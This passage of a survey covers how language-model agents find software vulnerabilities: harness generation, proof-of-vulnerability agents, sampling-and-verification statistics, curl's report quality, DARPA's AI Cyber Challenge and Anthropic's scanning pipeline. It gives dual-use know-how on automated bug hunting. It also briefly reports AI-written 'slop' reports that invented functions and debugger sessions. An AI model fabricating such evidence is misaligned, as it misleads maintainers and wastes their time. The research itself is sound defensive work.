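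Google therefore had a language model write harnesses. An existing tool, Fuzz Introspector, picked out promising code that fuzzing had barely reached. Google's framework put this code into a prompt, compiled the model's harness and sent any compiler errors back for another attempt. It then ran the harness and measured the change in coverage. This generate-and-check process filters out many bad harnesses without human help, but a harness that compiles and increases coverage can still misuse the library and cause false crashes.

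At first, none of the harnesses compiled. After several rounds of prompt changes, projects gained between 1.5% and 31% in coverage. Line coverage of tinyxml2, a small library for reading XML files, rose from 38% to 69%, which Google estimated would have taken a person at least a day. Another harness rediscovered a known vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in code that fuzzing had not previously covered.

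Google released the framework as open source in January 2024 (Google, 2024). By November, the language model was also running its harnesses, correcting their mistakes and making a first judgement about the cause of each crash. One harness for the SQLite database failed because it tried to open data in a table that did not exist, so the model added a command to create the table first. Google had also begun to include more context in the prompts, such as type definitions, existing tests and the places where other code calls the function.

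By then, the framework had added more than 370,000 lines of coverage across 272 C and C++ projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reports that the new harnesses found 26 previously unknown vulnerabilities in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One of them, in OpenSSL, had probably existed for two decades, and Google believed that no existing human-written harness could have exposed it.

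Another was in cJSON, a library for reading JSON data, in a function that already had a human-written harness. Google notes that the same lines can behave differently under other settings, which a new harness may try. These projects had already been fuzzed heavily, so the new harnesses are a more likely explanation for the finds than extra computing time. Still, 26 vulnerabilities is few beside the roughly 11,000 that OSS-Fuzz had helped fix in eight years. The count of newly covered lines also doesn't show how many of them handle untrusted input.

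Later systems give the model more freedom to investigate the code. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, a 2025 study, presents HarnessAgent, which succeeded in generating harnesses for more than 80% of the functions it attempted. Each success cost about 22 cents, against 6 cents with Google's framework, but judging by total costs, HarnessAgent succeeded on about 166 functions and Google's framework on about 113. In four of the libraries tested, HarnessAgent's harnesses exposed six real bugs and produced eight false reports. Its developers name cost and false reports as the two remaining obstacles to full automation.

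Work in 2026 has extended the approach to other languages and to more of the fuzzing process. In *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026), AI agents wrote harnesses for seven functions in six widely used Java libraries. All seven already had harnesses in OSS-Fuzz, yet 12-hour runs with the new ones found several previously unknown bugs. *FuzzAgent* (2026) uses several agents to manage library fuzzing from start to finish. Morales (2026) presents a ready-made workflow for developers who want an agent to do the fuzzing in *AI-powered fuzzing with the GitHub Security Lab Taskflow Agent*.

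### Agents that build the input themselves

A language model that reads the source code can also write the triggering input directly, such as the string "bad!" where a four-byte comparison defeats coverage feedback. Fuzzers and models find partly different bugs. Over six months, Google's AI system BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37 (Groß, 2026, *Fuzzers vs. AI*).

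Reading the code is harder when the conditions for a bug are scattered across many files. A model may then write an input that looks right but fails an early check, and the lack of a crash doesn't show which one. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) describes an agent that uses a coverage report from each failed attempt to revise its input. *SWE-Test* (2026) provides a way to measure how much such feedback helps. In each of its 60 tasks, drawn from 16 real C and C++ programs, an agent must find an input that makes the program take a particular branch. The agent attempts the same tasks with and without a tool that reports how close each input came.

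DrillAgent, which Li, Che and colleagues (2026) present in *Execution-State-Aware LLM Reasoning for Automated Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation*, combines coverage feedback with a sanitizer check. It starts with the source code and the location of a known flaw, so it has to prove a reported bug, not discover a new one. Its work has four phases:

1. **Analysis.** The agent works out the cause of the flaw, the command that runs the program and the chain of function calls leading to the faulty code. If a sanitizer report exists, it takes the chain from there.
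2. **Building.** It compiles one copy of the program to record coverage and another with a sanitizer. It also checks that the finished programs really contain the added code, because other build settings can silently remove it.
3. **Reaching the code.** It writes an input, runs the coverage copy and looks at which functions in the chain ran. It can ask for line-by-line coverage to see where the program turned away. It saves inputs that reach the last three functions in the chain.
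4. **Triggering the crash.** It modifies the saved inputs and runs them on the sanitizer copy. An attempt succeeds only if the sanitizer reports the expected kind of error at the expected place.

One test case was a flaw in GPAC, a multimedia toolkit. While merging parts of a video, GPAC treats one kind of object as another and then reads memory out of bounds. To trigger the flaw, the input must be a valid MP4 file split into fragments, or GPAC never starts merging, and it must also make GPAC compare the wrong kind of object. DrillAgent first learned to produce fragmented files that came close to the faulty code, then triggered the crash in the third round of the last phase. OpenHands, a general-purpose AI agent, had no spending limit but failed after 74 rounds. It kept switching between broken files that GPAC rejected and valid files that never reached the merging code.

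Li and colleagues tested DrillAgent on 190 known flaws from SEC-bench, a collection of real vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. It reproduced 55 of them, or 28.9%, and caused a different sanitizer error in another 12 cases. The average attempt took 11.5 minutes and cost $1.79. Li and colleagues also compared DrillAgent with OpenHands on a random sample of 60 flaws, running both with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model.

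| Agent | Budget per flaw | Flaws reproduced, out of 60 | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrillAgent | $1.50 | 15 | $7.72 |
| OpenHands | $1.50 | 6 | $15.30 |
| OpenHands | unlimited | 18 | $20.13 |

DrillAgent went over its budget, spending an average of $1.93 per flaw against $1.53 for OpenHands, but this small difference is unlikely to explain why it succeeded more than twice as often. With unlimited money, OpenHands reproduced slightly more flaws than DrillAgent on its small budget, so on this sample DrillAgent's design mainly reduced the cost of success. The headline claim that DrillAgent solves 52.8% more tasks is weaker evidence, since it compares 55 successes out of 190 with a leaderboard entry's 36 out of 200.

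With coverage feedback switched off, DrillAgent reproduced only 17 of 30 flaws that the full system had reproduced. That drop probably overstates the effect of the feedback, because the full system may have reproduced some of the 30 by luck and might not do so again. Removing the analysis of the flaw's cause reduced the number to 15, so analyzing the code beforehand seems to have mattered about as much as the feedback.

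## Why a cheap check makes many attempts worth running

DrillAgent knew where each flaw was and still failed on about seven in ten of them. An agent looking for unknown bugs has less to go on, so most of its attempts will find nothing. This need not matter if attempts are cheap and a program can pick out the few that succeed. The case for running many attempts rests on three premises:

1. Each attempt has some chance of finding a real bug.
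2. The attempts differ enough that later ones find bugs that earlier ones missed.
3. A verifier separates the real finds from the false ones at little cost.

If all three hold, a model that never changes and remembers nothing between attempts can still find rare bugs. Search then stands in for learning. A human bug hunter gets better with practice, whereas here the model stays the same and only the list of confirmed bugs grows. (Within a single attempt, the model may still run the program and revise its guess many times.)

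### How small chances add up

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With a success probability of *p* = 0.001 per attempt and *k* = 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Batches of this size contain one success on average, but about 37% contain none.

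| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 26% |

Repeated attempts can help when *p*, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is small, but not when it is zero. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 tries at each problem. On competition programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one try and 7.1% with 10,000. The eight Pythia models solved none, perhaps because their training data contained less code.

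### What the OpenBSD search cost

Carlini and colleagues used Claude Mythos Preview to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but they say that figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". Nobody could have picked that run in advance, so the cost of finding the flaw includes the failed runs.

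If an attempt costs *c* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of a success is *c*/*p*. At $20 per attempt and one success per thousand attempts, that is $20,000. The search also produced several dozen other findings, which lowers the average cost per finding. With 40 findings in all, for example, that average would be $500.

One success in a thousand runs gives only a very rough estimate of the true chance per run. The 95% confidence interval extends from about one in 40,000 to one in 180, so an identical second search might well have missed the flaw. Carlini and colleagues give costs for only two searches, this one and a search of FFmpeg. Both succeeded, so how often such a search finds nothing remains unknown.

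Each of the thousand runs started from a different file. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and the runs began with the most promising files. The one-in-a-thousand figure is therefore an average over files, most of which had no such flaw.

### What the check saves in human time

False reports take up people's time, which the precision formula doesn't include. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are real, and the verifier accepts all 10. The work left for people then depends on how many of the 990 false candidates it also accepts.

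The difference can be large. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a program and library for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he wrote that each report occupied three or four members of curl's security team for half an hour to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total.

| Check on 1,000 candidates | Reports to review | Precision | Hours of review | Hours per real bug |
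|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1% | 1,500–12,000 | 150–1,200 |
| Accepts 5% of false candidates | about 60 | 17% | 89–714 | 9–71 |
| Accepts 0.01% of false candidates | about 10 | 99% | 15–121 | 1.5–12 |

The check has to be stricter when real bugs are rarer. If a verifier accepts every real bug, its precision exceeds one half only when its false-acceptance rate *f* is lower than about *p*, the fraction of candidates that are real. If it accepts one false candidate in 1,000, its precision is 91% when one candidate in 100 is real, but only 9% when one in 10,000 is.

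Reviewing findings can easily cost more than searching for them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides, quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

That is about $72 per hour of an engineer's time. If every attempt also needs a check costing *v*, the expected cost of a success becomes (*c* + *v*)/*p*. For a search with OpenBSD's figures, an automatic check costing one cent per attempt would add $10 to the $20,000, while an hour of an engineer's time per attempt would add $72,000.

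Some of this work remains even with a crash check. After the search, Carlini and colleagues used another copy of the model to assess whether each bug was "real and interesting", and sent the most serious ones to professional reviewers before telling the software's developers. Carlini had earlier used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the Linux kernel. Lynch (2026), in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, reports that Carlini had not yet had time to check several hundred of the resulting crashes.

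### Sean Heelan's search without an execution check

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025) describes a similar search by the security researcher Sean Heelan, in which the model could not run any code. Heelan had found a use-after-free by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. To see whether OpenAI's o3 could find it too, Heelan gave the model about 3,300 lines of the relevant code and asked it 100 times to look for bugs of this type. The instructions urged o3 to report nothing rather than risk a false alarm.

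o3 found the bug in 8 runs, reported no bug in 66 and raised a false alarm in 28. (Heelan's figures add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off.) About 22% of its bug reports were therefore correct. At a success rate of 8%, 36 runs give a 95% chance of finding the bug at least once, but they also bring about ten false alarms. Someone who didn't already know the answer would have to investigate all of them.

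Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines, including the code for every command that ksmbd accepts. It found the known bug in only one of another 100 runs, but another report described a use-after-free that Heelan hadn't known about, in the code that logs a user off. One connection can free a user's record while another connection is still using it. The bug was real and was publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-37899.

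The search succeeded because an expert was willing to read the reports, even though Heelan estimated that there were 50 useless ones for every useful one. Some of o3's reports on the first bug explained why Heelan's own fix for it was inadequate, but Heelan noticed this only when going back to them later. With so many false alarms, Heelan doubted that anyone would have read each report carefully enough to spot this.

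A crash check would have removed most of the false alarms, but it might also have rejected the new bug, which depends on the timing of two threads.

### Report quality at curl

By October 2024, curl's bug bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities, had received 477 reports, and the project had confirmed 73 of them, or about 15% (*curl bug-bounty stats*, 2024). In the first half of 2025, the confirmed share fell to about 5%. Stenberg classed about 20% of that year's reports as "AI slop", so the 5% reflects poor reports by people as well as by language models.

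One slop report in Stenberg's slides named a function that did not exist, included an invented debugger session and described a crash that did not happen. A report that claims a crash is therefore no more credible than any other until someone runs the test. If curl had accepted only inputs that crash the program when run, it could have rejected this report automatically.

The project stopped paying for reports on February 1, 2026. In March it returned to HackerOne, the reporting platform it had left a month earlier, and the reports were much better. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the share of reports that were confirmed had recovered to 15–16%, while reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. By October, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that slop had practically disappeared and that AI had played some part in every recent report. Many reports now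 came with a working test that triggers the problem. Producing such a test used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's job.

Working tests may explain part of the improvement, but the models had also become better, and the end of the bounty had removed the financial incentive to submit guesses. Good reports did not reduce the workload. According to Stenberg's slides, each issue takes hours to days, and better reports take longer to assess. In one week of October, about ten reports arrived every day, according to Stenberg's weekly note of October 24, 2026.

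Precision also depends on what a report claims. In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, most of them with tests. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

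The last finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Still, 41 of the 45 findings (91%) identified something that needed fixing. They were very good bug reports but slightly worse than the pre-AI average as vulnerability reports, partly because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability.

The confirmed share varies widely between projects, from 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library, according to *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026).

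### Finding a right answer and recognising it

*Large Language Monkeys* measured how much repeated attempts help with and without a reliable check. Brown and colleagues compared "coverage", the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the attempts, with the share for which a system could also pick out a correct answer. This coverage is different from the code coverage that fuzzers measure.

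Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of 128 mathematics problems with 100 attempts at each, and for 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues had no automatic way to check the answers, so they tried choosing the most common answer or the one that a scoring model rated highest. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly. Even with 10,000 attempts, the system chose a wrong answer for more than half of the problems.

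Results were better where tests could check the answers. On a set of real programming issues, each with its own tests, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) named this difference between coverage and final success the generation-verification gap. The gap persists in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), where raising the number of attempts from 8 to 16 increased coverage on hard problems from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of the selected answers stayed at about 38%.

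Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived an exact formula for the effect of an imperfect verifier. Let *s* again be the share of correct candidates that it accepts. It then accepts any given attempt with probability *A* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If a system submits one accepted answer at random,

chance of submitting a correct answer = precision × (1 − (1 − *A*)ᵏ).

The second factor is at most 1, so the chance of submitting a correct answer can't exceed the verifier's precision, however large *k* gets. Suppose *p* = 0.001, *k* = 1,000 and the verifier accepts every correct candidate. With *f* = 5%, the chance is about 2%, and further attempts don't raise it. With *f* = 0.01%, it is about 61%, close to the 63% for a perfect verifier. A bug hunter can submit every accepted candidate instead of just one, so a poor check wastes reviewers' time but doesn't necessarily make them miss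 the bug.

Asking other language models to judge the candidates costs less than asking people, but the models often make the same mistakes as each other, a weakness that sanitizers don't have. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight model judges, so a second judge often failed to catch the first one's mistake.

Even so, *f* may rise as models improve. Iyengar found that on three sets of programming problems, incorrect programs written by stronger models were more likely to pass the tests. For crash checks, the corresponding risk is a crash in the harness.

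### When further attempts stop helping

The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead that half of all bugs have a 1-in-500 chance of being found per attempt and the other half have none. The average is still one in 1,000, but the chance of finding a randomly chosen bug in 1,000 attempts falls from 63% to 43%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%.

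Repeated attempts help less when some problems are much harder than others. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% per attempt on 128 mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them, but Iyengar used the success rates on individual problems to calculate that ten attempts would solve only 61%. The model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Switching to another model only partly helps, because problems that were hard for Llama-3-8B tended to be hard for Gemma-7B too (their success rates had a correlation of 0.80).

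Searchers therefore try to make their attempts differ. Carlini's script for the Linux kernel told the model to look at the next source file on each attempt, because it might otherwise have reported the same bug repeatedly. People who search independently can't coordinate this way. Several people run the same tools on curl's code, and Stenberg's slides list the resulting duplicates as one of the project's problems.

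Returns diminish even if the attempts are independent. If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.001 of finding a particular bug, the first 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of finding it, the next 1,000 add 23 percentage points, and the third 1,000 add 9. In practice the decline is usually steeper, because searches find the easy bugs first.

Bugs can remain after a search finds nothing. On August 24, 2026, Stenberg posted that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more in curl. The security company AISLE then ran its own system on the code and sent 29 reports, which led to six confirmed vulnerabilities (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). AISLE sells this system and has an interest in the comparison, though Stenberg's posts are public. In November, Anthropic's scanner found five more vulnerabilities, but curl's code had changed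 by then, and Anthropic may have used a different model.

A stronger model may help more than extra attempts. In Heelan's first test, o3 found the bug in 8 of 100 runs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 3 and the older Sonnet 3.5 in none. Sonnet 3.7 would need about 2.7 times as many runs to match o3's chance of success. Sonnet 3.5 might need far more, or might never find the bug, though 100 failures are also consistent with a success rate of up to 3%.

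Later models show similar jumps. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points to open-source software. At the two mildest of five severity levels, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes, more than twice as many as Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. The test doesn't show whether two or three runs of an older model would have closed the gap. Lynch reports that Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 found only a small fraction of what Opus 4.6 had found in the Linux kernel.

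A weaker model can be better value than a stronger one when it has a reasonable chance of success and its output can be checked reliably. On the programming issues in *Large Language Monkeys*, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6%, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%. With the same amount of computation, many attempts by a small Llama model beat fewer attempts by a large one on three sets of mathematics problems, but the large model almost always won on competition programming. *Revelio* uses cheap models to suggest many possible memory-safety bugs and tests them with a sanitizer.

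A crash check also can't improve a half-finished attempt. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that drawing more samples makes a useful candidate more likely to appear, but it also shows that a verifier of finished answers doesn't necessarily help choose between intermediate steps. In bug hunting, coverage feedback partly helps with that choice.

### Crashes as a training reward

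The same check can also help train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, found that rewards often come from sanitizer output, coverage or fuzzing results.

In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi describes training its models to write inputs that trigger known bugs. For each task, the model received the program's source code, a compiled harness and a description of the bug. OSS-Fuzz supplied tens of thousands of confirmed bugs for the tasks, which made up 4% of a training mix that was mostly programming.

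Xiaomi could not reward every crash, because an input to a complex C or C++ program may be able to trigger dozens of different ones. As with DrillAgent, an input succeeds only if the sanitizer reports the expected type of error in the expected place. A simple text comparison checks this, takes almost no compute, and gives the same answer every time. It can still reject a correct input, because the error name is the least reliable part of an ASan report.

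Xiaomi rejected two other checks. The first accepts an input if it crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired one. This check fails if the repair is incomplete or the two versions differ in other ways. The second uses a language model to judge the input, but the model's output for the same input can change between runs.

Training needs a higher *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, than search does. In training, MiMo-V2.6 made 16 attempts at each task, and any task on which all 16 succeeded or all 16 failed was discarded, because the model learns by comparing good attempts with bad ones. If *p* is 0.1, at least one of 16 attempts succeeds 81% of the time. If *p* is 0.001, this happens only 1.6% of the time, so the model learns almost nothing from such tasks. A search with thousands of attempts can still find bugs that are too rare to be of much use in this kind of training.

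Partial credit is one way around this. *Mastermind* (2026) trains a model to write short plans, which another agent follows to reproduce a known vulnerability. The reward depends on how many milestones the agent reaches, with the final one worth the most. Early milestones are judged from the record of the agent's actions, and later ones from the output of an automatic verifier.

There is still little evidence that crash rewards improve bug finding. Scores on Xiaomi's own security benchmark rose during training, but 96% of the training tasks were of other kinds and may have contributed to the rise. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security abilities, which they attribute to general progress in coding, reasoning and working independently.

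Training can also make a model worse at long searches. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that training on automatically checked answers can raise a model's success with one attempt while lowering its success with 256. Suppose a model has a 1% chance per attempt of finding each of ten bugs. A thousand attempts will almost certainly find all ten. If training raises the chance to 10% for five of the bugs and lowers it to zero for the others, the average attempt finds five times as many bugs, but no number of attempts will find the other five.

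## What AI systems have found with crash checks

The first systems to pair a language model with a crash check used general-purpose models, without the reward training that Xiaomi later tried. In 2024, these systems could solve small artificial test programs. In autumn 2026, the maintainer of one hobby project received 372 tested bug reports in a single email.

### Naptime and Big Sleep

Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, presented an early system of this kind in June 2024. The system, described in *Project Naptime* (Glazunov and Brand, 2024), gives a language model the tools of a human researcher: a code browser, a Python interpreter for building inputs, and a debugger for running the target program, which is compiled with ASan. When the model reports success, a separate controller checks whether the program crashed. Glazunov and Brand call this principle "Perfect Verification".

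Naptime's developers had hoped that a model would explore several theories about a program within one attempt, but this proved very inefficient. The system instead makes several independent attempts of up to 16 steps each, and its controller picks out the successes.

They tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a set of small artificial programs from Meta. In Meta's version of the test, a model reads the source code and must answer at once with an input, without writing out any reasoning or running anything. These are GPT-4 Turbo's results on the harder group of programs, where the task is to cause a crash:

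| Setup | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, ordinary build | 16% | not reported |
| Meta's prompt, ASan build | 32% | 42% |
| Naptime | 36% | 76% |

Switching to an ASan build doubled the score with the same model, presumably because some of the inputs the model produced had caused memory errors that had no visible effect. Naptime's tools raised the score only slightly on a single attempt but nearly doubled it over 20 attempts.

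Glazunov and Brand's headline result is an improvement of up to 20 times. That figure comes from an easier group of tests and compares one attempt in Meta's setup with at least ten in Naptime. With 20 attempts in each setup, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 in Meta's and 1.00 in Naptime, a fivefold improvement.

The verification also produced false positives. Many of the harder programs contained an assertion that failed unless a certain input character was a hexadecimal digit. Almost any careless input therefore crashed the program, and the controller counted the crash as a success although no memory error had occurred. After Glazunov and Brand removed the assertion, the 76% in the table fell to 55%.

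Later in 2024, Naptime became Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind, and the team turned to real software, the widely used database engine SQLite. Google Project Zero (2024) gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that the developers might have missed. This is easier than an open-ended search because the agent can use each change to infer where to look and what kind of mistake to expect.

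In one attempt, an agent running Gemini 1.5 Pro started from a large change and ended up finding a bug only loosely related to it. SQLite numbers the columns of a table from zero and uses −1 for the row's identifier. One function did not handle the −1, so a query on the identifier made it write before the start of an array.

The check here was an assertion, not a sanitizer. The agent had a debugging build of SQLite, in which the developers had included a test of the column number just before the faulty write. Ordinary releases omit that test, so the write would corrupt a pointer that the program uses moments later. The crash also helped the agent understand the bug. Its account had been vague, but after the crash it worked out the cause and wrote a clear report.

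SQLite's developers fixed the bug the day they received the report, before the faulty code appeared in an official release. Google Project Zero believed the discovery was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory-safety bug in widely used software.

Fuzzers had missed the bug partly because one existing harness left out the component that contains the function and another used an older version of the code. But when the team ran AFL on a suitable build, with starting inputs that contained the right keywords, it still found nothing in 150 hours of processor time. Coverage was a poor guide to this bug, and AFL handles text formats such as database queries badly because most of the changes it makes to an input produce invalid text. The team still thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably find at least as many vulnerabilities as their agent.

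### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a much larger test between 2023 and 2025. In its AI Cyber Challenge, systems competed to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects written in C and Java. They mostly modelled these flaws on old vulnerabilities but wrote them afresh so that language models could not have memorised them. An input that triggered a flaw earned up to two points, and a working repair earned up to six. Both values fell by up to half as time ran out.

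DARPA (2024) reported the results of the AI Cyber Challenge semifinal, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reported the results of the final.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The figures for the final combine the results of seven teams, so a flaw counts as found if any team found it. Twelve of the real flaws (those the organisers had not planted) were in Java code and six were in C. The teams also supplied 11 repairs for real flaws. A later count, in daily.dev's summary of an Open Source Security Foundation article, gives 27 confirmed real flaws.

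DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful submission: a triggering input, a repair, a correct verdict on someone else's bug report, or a bundle that links these. Several tasks could therefore concern the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models, and found 72 planted and real flaws. The average cost per flaw was therefore about $5,000, including the repairs.

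It is harder to say how much of this success came from language models. For comparison, *SoK*, a 2026 study of the final by Zhang, Park and colleagues (not the sanitizer survey of the same title cited earlier), tested an ordinary fuzzer on the same planted flaws. The fuzzer used 16 processor cores per harness for up to six hours, and in three runs it found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, partly because the Java programs expected more structured input.

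The fuzzer had an advantage over the teams because Zhang and colleagues gave it only the harnesses that led to a flaw. One project in the competition had 55 harnesses to choose from. The teams still found at least 20 flaws that the fuzzer missed.

In most of the finalists' systems, a language model wrote scripts that produced promising inputs, and a fuzzer then mutated those inputs. Even an input that failed to trigger a bug could be useful, because one that comes close is a good starting point for mutation. The fuzzer's coverage data also showed the model where its inputs were getting stuck.

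Reliability had a large effect on the ranking. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. The second- and third-place systems both stopped working long before the 143-hour final ended. Another system produced more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. Zhang and colleagues, many of them from Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, conclude that a system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

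The teams published their code, but other people found it hard to use. Chin, Kim and colleagues explain in *OSS-CRS* (2026) that every system depended on the competition's cloud set-up, which the organisers later shut down. The winner's system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues adapted it to run locally and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, including three of high severity. FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed system, had a simpler design, and AI tools wrote more than 90% of its code. It has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, according to daily.dev.

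### Anthropic's searches with Claude

Some of the competition's systems had dozens of components. The pipeline that Anthropic used with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 is much simpler, as Carlini and colleagues describe it:

1. **Isolation.** A container with no connection to the internet or other systems holds the program and its source code.
2. **Ranking.** The model rates each file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1. One that reads raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5.
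3. **Search.** Many agents work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-rated ones. Each agent's prompt is a single paragraph that amounts to a request to find a security vulnerability.
4. **Testing.** The agent reads the code, forms a suspicion and runs the program to test it, adding debugging code or using a debugger where that helps. It finishes by reporting either that there is no bug or that it has found one, with an input that demonstrates it and steps to reproduce it.
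5. **Review.** A final agent receives each report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting.

The crash check is most useful in the testing step, where an agent can discard a wrong theory before anyone else sees it. The final reviewer removes bugs that are real but would affect almost nobody, which ASan can't do.

Anthropic had used the same simple set-up with earlier models. The best evidence for it is the 112 Firefox bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 found, because Firefox's developers judged them rather than Anthropic. They confirmed all 112, though the true share of false reports could still be as high as about 3%. The result also covers only the bugs that Anthropic chose to send.

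Mythos Preview's search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000, half as much as the OpenBSD search. It found several important vulnerabilities in the code for H.264, H.265, AV1 and other formats, and FFmpeg's developers fixed three of them in version 8.1. As of April 2026, Carlini and colleagues had encountered no false positives in this work, which they attribute to ASan.

FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs, yet the H.264 flaw described earlier went undetected for 16 years. The decoder fails only when one frame contains 65,536 slices, and coverage feedback does little to guide a fuzzer there because a frame with 200 slices runs much the same code as one with 60,000. AFL also groups all branch counts of 128 or more together, so adding slices soon stops counting as progress.

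The frame's size is another obstacle. If each slice covers its own block of 16 by 16 pixels, the frame needs almost 17 million pixels. A harness with a limit of one million pixels, like the example in the section on fuzzing, would reject it.

None of this matters to someone reading the source code, who can see both the 16-bit table and the unlimited 32-bit counter. The model had to notice the mismatch and then build one very unusual file to test it. The mismatch was not obvious, since human reviewers had also overlooked it. One case is not enough to estimate how many bugs are easier for a fuzzer to find than for a model.

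Outsiders could check only a small part of Anthropic's results when it published them. Carlini and colleagues reported thousands more vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical, but developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the model's findings, and publishing the rest would have put users at risk. One of the unnamed flaws is in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps different customers' programs apart on a shared server. The flaw let a program inside one virtual machine write to the host's memory, even though the monitor's developers used a memory-safe language.

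For findings like this, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the unpublished document. It promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the document existed in April and has not changed since, but this does not confirm that the document is correct.

Searches have since become larger. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a search of the Linux kernel that validated 948 flaws and cost $1.2 million.

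### The 372 reports on radare2

Most published accounts of such searches come from the organisations that ran them. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) gives the view of a maintainer who receives the findings. The pseudonymous author maintains radare2 largely alone and as a hobby. The open-source toolkit, which is used to examine compiled programs, has more than a million lines of code.

In October 2026, pancake signed radare2 up for Anthropic's free scanning service, which later sent curl 45 findings. Two weeks after signing up, pancake received 372 reports by email. The reports included an input or script to reproduce the problem, ASan crash logs, instructions, an explanation and a proposed fix. pancake tested every report and found no false positives.

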